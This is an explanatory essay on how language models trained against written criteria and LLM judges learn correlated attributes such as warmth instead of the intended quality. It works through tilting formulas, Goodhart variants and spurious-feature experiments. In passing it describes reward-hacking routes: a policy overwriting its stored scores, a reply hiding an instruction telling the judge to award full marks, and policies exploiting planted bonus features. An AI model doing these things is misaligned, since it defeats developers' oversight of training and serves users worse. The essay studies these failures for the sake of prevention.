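# When a written criterion is optimized through a correlated attribute

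## Background: a criterion in words, a judge and a model trained to please it

Developers train language models partly on scores. For arithmetic or code, a program can compute the score by checking the answer. No such program exists for qualities like "focused", "helpful" or "professional", so developers describe the quality in words and have a judge, either a person or another language model, decide how well each output meets the description. The model in training then shifts towards outputs that score well. This depends on the judge assessing the quality described. Sometimes the judge relies on an attribute that usually accompanies that quality, and the model learns to produce that attribute.

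In an invented example, a customer of an online furniture shop writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks what happens next. One reply apologises in half a sentence, confirms that the warranty covers the damage, gives the delivery date for a new leg and names a person to call if it doesn't arrive. The other thanks the customer for getting in touch, says how sorry the whole team is, adds that the customer's happiness means everything to the shop, and promises that somebody will look into it soon. A judge asked to pick the more professional reply chooses the second, warmer one.

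The *criterion* here is the written request to "prefer the more professional reply". The *target attribute* is what its author meant, which in this shop is handling the problem competently and in a manner that suits a business. The *correlate* is warmth, a different attribute that often accompanies the target because well-run customer service tends to be both competent and friendly. The *policy* is the model in training, which drafts the replies, and the *judge* compares them.

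Warmth is usually a fair clue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these training methods, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one recommends practising a few times, sleeping and not overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points that the audience should remember. The warm reply also gives more specific advice. A judge that scored only tone and a judge that scored only advice would both choose it, so nobody could tell from that choice which judge had made it. The two judges would choose differently between the furniture replies, because the friendlier one is less competent.

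### The judge

A language model judge is usually a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early evaluation of chat models. It contains a user's question, two assistants' answers and an instruction to choose the better answer, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also contains instructions not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants influence the verdict. It lists these biases, which the designers already knew about, but not warmth.

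A judge can also work from a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit, independently checkable criteria for assessing model outputs. Rubrics began as an evaluation tool, and developers now also use them to produce training rewards. In practice, some criteria are much easier to check than others. One rubric in Lambert's book, for a request to suggest obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which anyone can count. It also requires "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which presents the judge with much the same difficulty as "professional" does.

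### From verdicts to training signal

The most direct route uses the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes a reply, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Lambert gives the core of the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives reply *a* to prompt *s*, the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes this reply more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good the reply was. A positive Ψ makes the reply more likely and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

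One common variant sets Ψ to the reply's score minus the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. Suppose the policy drafts four equally competent replies to the furniture customer, and the judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4, from warmest to coolest. The warmest reply gets 8 − 5.33 = 2.67, the coolest gets 4 − 6.67 = −2.67, and the two in the middle get zero. The update moves the policy towards warmth, although the replies did not differ in professionalism. Many training set-ups limit this shift by adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common and that many developers of reasoning models leave it out.

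Developers can also collect verdicts beforehand and train a *reward model* on them, which gives each reply a numerical score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that reply A beats reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reply that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded verdicts. But each record shows only which reply won, not why. If the warmer reply won most of the time, a reward model that tracks warmth fits the data well, and it then scores replies that the original judge never saw.

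Selecting among replies can have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates *n* replies, a reward model or judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. *Rejection sampling* also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring replies. According to Lambert, successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt. With that many candidates, even a slight bias towards warmth in the scores has many chances to affect which replies are selected.

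The judge's verdicts may come from people or from a model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. In *learning from AI feedback*, a language model makes the comparisons instead. The best-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers and principles from a written *constitution*, and selects the answer that better fits the principles. In an earlier stage, the policy revises its own answers using such principles and trains on the revisions. AI feedback is appealing partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI model costs under a cent.

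Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Bias matters more here because a model can learn an error that points the same way in every comparison. But the rule somewhat understates the bias of human judges, since the best evidence that judges substitute one attribute for another comes from experiments on people.

### Attribute substitution

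The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2012) gave a general account of this kind of error in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002, and called it *attribute substitution*. Someone who has to assess one attribute of an object instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as the answer to the original question.

*Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question stirred up a feeling about romantic life, which students then reported as their general happiness.

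In a stricter test, one group of people read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. A separate group ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told this second group that the sketch was based on personality tests of dubious validity, so they should have relied mostly on how many students each field has. Instead, their average rankings correlated almost perfectly with the resemblance rankings (0.98) and negatively with the estimated sizes of the fields (−0.63).

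This kind of substitution happens only when the target is hard to assess, a related attribute comes readily to mind, and no check catches the swap. The furniture case fits. To tell whether a reply is professional in the shop's sense, the judge would have to work out whether the warranty applies, whether the promised date is realistic and whether anything is missing, while friendliness is visible in every sentence. Kahneman argued that people like or dislike things automatically, which makes liking a candidate for substitution whenever a task calls for a favourable or unfavourable response. A pleasant reply could then win on "professional", "clear" and "trustworthy", which is close to the halo effect, where a general impression makes separate ratings more alike.

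The missing check is the least intuitive of these conditions, because people who know better often fail to check. Kahneman cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) got it wrong, most likely by giving the tempting answer of ten cents. A few seconds of checking would have led them to the correct answer, five cents. In the online text of the 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) called substitution a "silent process". The substitute is relevant to the task and comes to mind with high confidence, so people have little reason to question it.

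Kahneman explained this pattern in people by a fast, intuitive mode of thought that a slow, deliberate one supervises only loosely. A language model that scores warm replies as more professional shows the same pattern in its verdicts, but this does not establish that the mechanism is the same. The model might give these verdicts because its training text applied the word "professional" mostly to courteous writing, or because earlier training on human preferences raised its scores for friendly text in general.

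The description is still useful without the mechanism because it predicts which errors a judge will make. In Kahneman's example, people judge how far away mountains are by how blurred they look. Blur is a good cue, but relying on it makes mountains seem too far away in haze and too near on clear days. Likewise, a judge that relies on warmth should overrate friendly but incompetent replies and underrate competent but curt ones.

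### Failures that resemble it

Random error in the judge is a different problem from substitution. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how consistently language models judge various criteria, on a scale where 0.7 is the conventional minimum. For the understandability of replies in TopicalChat, a collection of conversations, every model scored between 0.34 and 0.53. For helpfulness and complexity in HelpSteer-2, a set of rated assistant replies, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.89. A judge at the low end adds noise, much of which cancels over many comparisons, but the error from substitution does not cancel. Even a highly reliable judge can have this problem, since a judge that measured only warmth could do so very consistently. Setting a judge's sampling temperature to zero, a common practice that makes its verdicts less variable, therefore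 does not protect against substitution.

A rubric can also leave something out. If the shop's rubric covers greeting, grammar and apology but never mentions the delivery date, a judge can apply every item faithfully and still pass a useless reply. Chen and colleagues report a result by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the set completely fails to capture. The result doesn't establish whether anyone cares about that function. The shop can fix an omission by adding the missing item, but substitution can persist because the judge may score the new item by warmth too.

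Disagreement over a word is harder to distinguish from substitution. Some people would say that warmth is part of being professional, and by their standard a judge that counts it as such has made no mistake. Kahneman considered a similar objection, that respondents had merely understood the question differently, and granted that it is sometimes right. For example, people can reasonably take a question about who will win a basketball game to mean which team is stronger. It is much less plausible that educated people think "probable" means "similar". Part of his evidence for real substitution is that people modify or abandon their answer when they notice it. A similar test works for a written criterion. If the shop's manager sees both furniture replies and says that the warm one is what "professional" was supposed to mean, the judge was right. So a charge of substitution always needs some evidence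 of what whoever wrote the criterion meant, and for many published criteria there is little such evidence.

Tampering with the scoring system can raise a policy's score regardless of the quality of its replies. A policy with access to the file that stores its scores might overwrite them, or a reply might contain a hidden instruction telling the judge to award full marks. Researchers often call both tampering and learning a correlate "reward hacking", though the two need different remedies. Better access controls would stop a policy from editing its scores, but they would not correct a judge that has not been tampered with and still picks the wrong furniture reply.

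### Three links

The full phenomenon occurs only if the judge relies on the correlate, the policy changes the correlate, and the target does not change with it.

A judge relies on warmth if its score for professionalism changes when someone makes a reply warmer but leaves the warranty, the date and the contact person unchanged. This is a property of the judge alone, and training a policy against that judge may not change how warm the policy's replies are. The policy might already write replies as warm as the judge rewards, or a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model might keep it from changing much. Measuring the effect of training on warmth requires comparing the policy's replies before and after training.

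A policy that has become much warmer may have done no harm. If its replies also became more competent, just as the warm reply in Lambert's presentation example is more useful than the blunt one, the shop got what it wanted even with an imperfect judge. There is harm only if professionalism falls, stays flat or rises much less than the score. This link is the hardest to establish because it requires a measure of professionalism that does not depend on warmth. A second language model given the same question may also score warm replies higher, and if it does, its agreement with the first is not evidence that the replies improved.

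## Theory: why optimization can raise the correlate and lose the target

### The policy that training aims for

Developers usually want a trained policy that scores well without straying far from the policy they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives reply *y* to a prompt, and s(y) the judge's score for that reply. A common objective is to choose the new policy π that maximizes

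E_π[s(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the new policy's replies. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's replies. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the old one rarely gave. The constant β sets the price of this movement. The best policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

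where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one substitution. Replacing π₀(y) with Z · π*(y) · exp(−s(y)/β) turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and a divergence cannot be negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

The formula reweights the starting policy, which is called exponential tilting. If one reply scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. So 1/β measures the strength of optimization. Some papers, including Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use β for this strength instead of for the weight on the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret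 the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the scores as evidence. On that reading, if a judge mistakes warmth for professionalism, its scores are bad evidence, and the update does not correct for the error.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate this optimum. Without the penalty, the ideal policy would give only top-scoring replies, but real training runs end well before that. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping the run earlier. 1/β is therefore also a reasonable, if rough, stand-in for the length of training.

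One consequence of the formula does most of the work in what follows. Let T(y) be any attribute of a reply, such as professionalism. Differentiating its average under π* gives

d E[T] / d(1/β) = Cov(T, s)

where the covariance is taken over the replies that the tilted policy gives *at that strength*. Professionalism improves for as long as the more professional of the current replies tend to score higher, and it starts to fall when that relationship reverses. A correlation measured before training settles only the first step.

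### A correlation that never breaks

Suppose that professionalism and warmth are both numbers and that, across the starting policy's replies to a prompt, they are jointly Gaussian. Each follows a bell curve, and on average one rises in a straight line with the other. Let μ hold the two means and let Σ be the covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance off it. The judge adds up the attributes with weights w. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(score/β) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same Σ, whose mean is

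μ + Σw/β

If a judge scores only warmth, then w = (0, 1). When both attributes have a standard deviation of one and their correlation is 0.6, Σw = (0.6, 1). At 1/β = 1, warmth rises by 1 and professionalism by 0.6. At 1/β = 5, warmth rises by 5 and professionalism by 3. Professionalism, the target, keeps improving even though the judge gives it no weight. It improves less than it would under a judge that scored professionalism alone, which would raise it by 1 at 1/β = 1 and by 5 at 1/β = 5.

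Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, found a similar result for selection by threshold, which keeps only outputs that score above some level. If the goal and the judge's error are jointly Gaussian and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal value keeps growing as the threshold rises, while the correlation between score and goal among the kept outputs shrinks to zero. They call this case "benign". A developer who tests a judge only on top-scoring replies, and finds that its scores barely correlate with the goal there, therefore can't conclude that selecting by those scores did any harm.

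If the target and the correlate are negatively correlated, optimization can lower the target even when the judge gives it positive weight. For example, if replies have a limited length and friendly sentences leave less room for practical details, warmth and professionalism could correlate at −0.6. A judge with weights of 1 on professionalism and 2 on warmth would then shift professionalism by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per unit of 1/β, so professionalism would fall from the first step.

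The Gaussian model also assumes that the relationship between warmth and professionalism stays linear even at extreme values. Under this assumption, with a correlation of 0.6, replies that are five standard deviations warmer than usual are on average three standard deviations more professional, whereas real replies that warm would more likely be absurd.

### A correlation that breaks

Suppose instead that the starting policy gives five kinds of reply to the furniture customer, and that the judge awards one point for warmth and two for gushing.

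| Kind of reply | Share at the start | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and warm | 40% | 1 |
| Professional and cool | 10% | 0 |
| Unprofessional and warm | 10% | 1 |
| Unprofessional and cool | 39% | 0 |
| Unprofessional and gushing | 1% | 2 |

Warmth is a good predictor of professionalism here. Of the replies that score 1, 80 percent are professional, compared with about 20 percent of those that score 0. Over all replies, the correlation between the score and professionalism is 0.54.

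At 1/β = 1, each share is multiplied by 2.718 for every point of score. In the order of the table, the weights become 1.087, 0.100, 0.272, 0.390 and 0.074, which add up to 1.923. The professional share is (1.087 + 0.100) / 1.923, or 62 percent. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

| 1/β | Professional | Gushing | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 62% | 4% | 0.78 |
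| 2 | 65% | 12% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 56% | 28% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 20% | 75% | 1.75 |

The professional share peaks just under 65 percent at 1/β ≈ 1.8 and falls back to 50 percent at about 3.4. The mean score rises throughout. The covariance between score and professionalism starts at 0.14, reaches zero where the share peaks, and is −0.14 at 1/β = 3.

A developer who stopped at 1/β = 1 and asked people to compare the replies would find a real improvement, and could reasonably conclude that the judge works, which would be true at that strength. But the score would keep rising in the same way past the peak, so if the developer then trained for longer, they could not tell from the score that the replies were getting worse.

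Mild optimization also has a drawback that can't be seen in the professional share. At 1/β = 2, replies that are professional and cool have dropped from 10 percent to 2 percent, so a customer who prefers three plain sentences almost never gets them. At the same β, a judge that gave one point for professionalism and nothing for warmth would have raised the professional share to 88 percent.

The whole reversal comes from replies that made up 1 percent of the total. Someone who read 100 random replies would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar but simpler model, with one good output and rare bad ones that the judge overrates. The judge's average error on typical outputs is small because the bad ones are rare, but with enough optimization the policy produces almost only bad outputs.

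Rarity offers limited protection because the weights grow exponentially with 1/β. Gushing replies overtake the ordinary warm ones at 1/β ≈ 3.9, and if they were ten thousand times rarer, they would still do so at about 13. Rarity protects better in practice, because a policy that learns from its own sampled replies may never produce one that rare.

Best-of-*n* sampling shows the same rise and fall. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of *n* replies and breaks ties at random, the professional share is 50 percent for a single reply, 74 percent for 6, 72 percent for 10, 59 percent for 30 and 6 percent for 256. The 10 to 30 samples common in rejection sampling would already be past the peak.

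A flawed judge does not always produce this curve. If it adds the same constant to every score, the ranking of replies stays correct and optimization does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. They state that true quality can change direction at most once as optimization strengthens under best-of-*n* and exponential tilting. This holds only if quality also changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does here, where 20 percent of replies are professional at score 0, 80 percent at score 1 and none at score 2. A judge with several kinds of error could make quality rise and fall more than once.

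### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, three of which bear directly on a judge that rewards a correlate.

In the **regressional** case, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. In the simplest model, the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the real fraction of each point gained is then Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), so half of the gain is real if the two variances are equal. Every imperfect judge causes some loss of this kind, but it only makes the improvement smaller than the score suggests. So when Gao and colleagues measured true quality rising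 and then falling, they concluded that something else had to be involved.

Heavy-tailed noise is an exception. Its extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, so the highest scores can come almost entirely from error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between score and goal can turn negative among the top scores. A KL penalty doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while staying very close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

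This matters less for a judge that grades from 1 to 10, because a bounded score has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They prove that light-tailed error is harmless in the long run, but only if the error is independent of true quality, which they doubt it is in practice. The error is clearly not independent in the furniture example, where the judge overrates gushing replies and gushing replies are always unprofessional. That dependence was enough to ruin the policy, even though no score was above 2.

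**Extremal error** can occur when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The gushing replies are an example. Gao and colleagues give another. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal error, and mention that policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones were preferable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as the easiest form to beat, since one can calculate how far to discount a high score using Bayes' rule. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the relationship changes suddenly.

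**Causal.** Two attributes can go together because they share a cause. Companies that train their staff well may send messages that are both friendly and competent. Adding a friendly sentence to a message makes it friendlier but no more competent, because the staff are no better trained. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

Exponential tilting on its own does not do this, because it only reweights complete replies that the starting policy could already give. Any correlation among those replies counts, whatever its cause. Actual training changes parameters that all replies share, so it can teach a policy the general habit of opening with thanks. A judge may also have learned the link between warmth and professionalism from the messages of thousands of companies, some well run and some not. One policy's replies to one customer do not vary in how well run the company is, so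 the link may be much weaker among them, or missing.

In the **adversarial** form, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. A policy that worked out what its judge rewards and deliberately wrote for it would make matters worse, but the worked example doesn't require such a policy, because the calculation uses only shares and scores.

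### What preference data cannot settle

The reward can go wrong because the judge relies on warmth, but a reward model can also learn to reward warmth when all the verdicts it was trained on were correct.

Suppose a reward model scores replies as a · professionalism + b · warmth and learns *a* and *b* from recorded comparisons. The probability that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the winning reply in every recorded pair is one point more professional and one point warmer, that difference is always a + b. The data can then show that a + b is positive, but not how the sum divides between the two weights. The weights (a, b) = (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 3) fit equally well, although the last gives the more professional of two equally warm replies a lower score. More pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

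In practice, the two attributes will diverge in some pairs, so the question can be answered in principle, though the answer may be very imprecise. In ordinary regression, if two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, estimating their separate weights takes about five times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99, it takes about fifty times as much. A few dozen comparisons between competent but curt replies and friendly but useless ones could therefore improve the estimate more than thousands of ordinary pairs.

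*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the general problem that several reward functions can be consistent with the same data source, even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. Adding 5 to every score is harmless because the constant cancels in Z. Replacing professionalism with warmth is harmless only while the policy keeps to replies where the two agree, and optimization creates an incentive to produce replies where they differ.

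Testing a reward model on more comparisons of the same kind does not reveal the problem either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on about 52,000 comparisons each, labeled using a known true reward. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The reward model predicted held-out preferences with 98 percent accuracy, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the true reward. Nearly all the recorded movements had approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one at the mouth. In a second task, scratching an itch, the reward model was 93 percent accurate, but the robot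 trained on it succeeded in 1 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent for one trained on the true reward.

These robots are far removed from customer service, but the true reward in the experiment was known exactly, unlike in studies of "professional". Neither a careless judge nor a shortage of data can explain the failure.

A correct reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy also has to generalize. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents could learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

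### Why the cheaper attribute moves more

Even when a judge gives real weight to both attributes, optimizing against its scores may change the policy mostly in warmth. In the Gaussian model, moving an attribute's mean by δ, independently of the others, adds δ²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence, where σ is the attribute's standard deviation among the starting policy's replies. A shift of a given size therefore adds less divergence when the replies already vary a lot in that attribute. If warmth and competence are uncorrelated and the judge weighs them equally, but warmth has a standard deviation of 2 and competence of 1, the optimum moves warmth four times as far as competence.

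The extreme case, in which the target hardly varies between replies, is probably common. If the policy has no access to the shop's delivery schedule, it can give the correct date only by luck. Accuracy about the date then hardly varies between replies, and giving it more weight in the rubric can't raise it much. Optimization can still raise friendliness, because any policy can add a friendly sentence.

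Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly a policy finds a feature that its judge scores too highly. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary language model judge's score whenever a reply contained a planted feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each combination of the four features and two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

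Runs began to exploit the bonus sooner when the planted feature had accompanied good work early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in successful replies divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. The run with the lowest ratio, 0.53, began to exploit the bonus at step 478, and one with a ratio of 1.02 did so at step 68. Within each dataset, runs with higher ratios always started earlier. The covariance formula predicts this because a planted feature's average grows with its covariance with the total score, which includes its covariance with both honest quality and the bonus, so both raise the average when the feature accompanies good work.

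How easily the policy could produce the feature also mattered. When asked directly, the model produced the planted words, blessings and self-praise in 95 to 100 percent of attempts, but the format in only 66 percent. The format also spread more slowly than the others once the policy had found it, though the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only one run. Both results suggest that training first finds the correlates that look most like quality and are easiest for the policy to produce.

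### When a good enough correlate is harmless

There is a serious case for not worrying about this. Every judge is imperfect, warmth does go with professionalism, and developers don't optimize without limit. In the worked example, the shop was better off at every strength up to 3.4. If that is typical, a developer with a decent judge and moderate training has little to fear.

The covariance formula supports the first part of this argument. If the score and the target correlate positively among the starting policy's own replies, a small enough amount of optimization always improves the target, though it is harder to say how much is small enough.

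Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that depends on how strong the correlation is and how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and reward hacking as doing worse than that policy on the true reward. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary driving, higher speed goes with shorter journey times. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

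Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a related bound. In standard deviations of the target,

gain in target ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

*r* is the correlation at the start, *g* is the gain in average score in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the starting policy's replies. The first term is the part of the gain predicted from the score. The second is the loss if all movement of the policy not explained by the score did as much damage as possible.

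For the furniture replies at 1/β = 1, the two terms are 0.27 and 0.12, so the guaranteed gain is 0.15 standard deviations. This puts the professional share at 57 percent or more, and the actual share is 62 percent. Above 1/β ≈ 1.7, the bound no longer rules out harm. At 1/β = 2, it guarantees a share of only 41 percent, although the actual share is close to its peak. The bound is conservative because it holds for every target with the same correlation, including targets much worse than this one.

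The argument holds under fairly specific conditions. The correlation must exist among the policy's own replies, not just in the text that shaped the judge. The policy must stay close to its starting point, and closer still when the correlation is weak. If optimization is stronger, the highest-scoring replies must also be good, even if the starting policy rarely produces them.

The correlation coefficient gives very little information about that last condition. If the starting policy gave no gushing replies, the correlation in the worked example would be 0.60 instead of 0.54. Few developers would treat judges with those two correlations differently. But as optimization gets stronger, the professional share rises towards 80 percent without the gushing replies and falls towards zero with them.

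Stopping in time also requires a measure of the target that does not share the judge's error. A developer who has only the judge's score knows that the target peaks but cannot tell whether training has passed that point.

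## Classifier experiments: how models come to rely on spurious features

Unlike that developer, researchers who study classifiers usually have a measure of the target that does not share the model's error. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and its test examples come with correct labels. An experimenter can therefore pick examples in which a familiar cue points to the wrong label, and count the model's mistakes. Many of the terms and tests that researchers now apply to judges come from experiments of this kind, mostly from 2018 to 2022. The models in those experiments were tiny by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do, but researchers still use the designs.

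A *spurious feature* is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label describes. For example, grass in a photograph predicts the label "cow" because most photographed cows stand on grass, even though the label describes only the animal.

### Predicting the label from half the input

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two large data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

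Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label. A model given only part of the input is called a *partial-input baseline*. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study in which hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten data sets.

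The clues came from the workers' habits. They often wrote "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise. "Cat" was also associated with contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many premises described photographs of dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, since workers often made them by adding a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

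A partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. This suggests that the model relied partly on the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

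Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes evidence against contradiction. Writing better examples helps more than deleting easy ones. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian data set, models that saw only the hypothesis scored about 60 percent on sentences written by ordinary annotators and clearly lower on sentences written by experts.

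### The same test on rubrics

The test can be run on anything that should not determine the answer alone, including the surface features of replies in a benchmark for judges. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran it on rubrics. Their judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, read a health conversation, a reply and one rubric item written by a clinician, and decided whether the reply met the item. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the text of the item alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was 80 to 88 percent, depending on which of four models had written the replies. A constant guess would score 50 percent. Plain accuracy would mislead here because the verdicts were so lopsided that, in the larger of the two HealthBench sets, always giving the most common one would be right for 78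 to 89 percent of items.

Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the SNLI result. The SNLI workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, which balanced the labels. The rubric items have no such balance, and some are harder to meet than others. If most replies leave out the exact dose of a drug, an item that requires it will usually fail, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric.

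Bagaria and colleagues added two experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, another model wrote two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy the item and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the reply meant to satisfy the item and failed the other in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8 percent and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would have produced the right pattern in 25 percent of pairs.

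The second experiment kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the rubric item. The verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for replies by one model and 32.2 percent for another. The experiment counted every unchanged verdict as an error by the judge, which is too strict, because a reply that never mentions antibiotics meets neither an item that requires recommending them nor one that requires advising against them. In nearly all the unchanged cases, the judge failed the reply both times. That could be because the reply met neither version of the item or because the judge's verdicts depend little on the item. The first experiment is more convincing, though it covers one small judge and depends on how well a model wrote the contrasting replies.

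### Examples where the shortcut fails

A hypothesis-only model cannot reveal shortcuts that use both sentences. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

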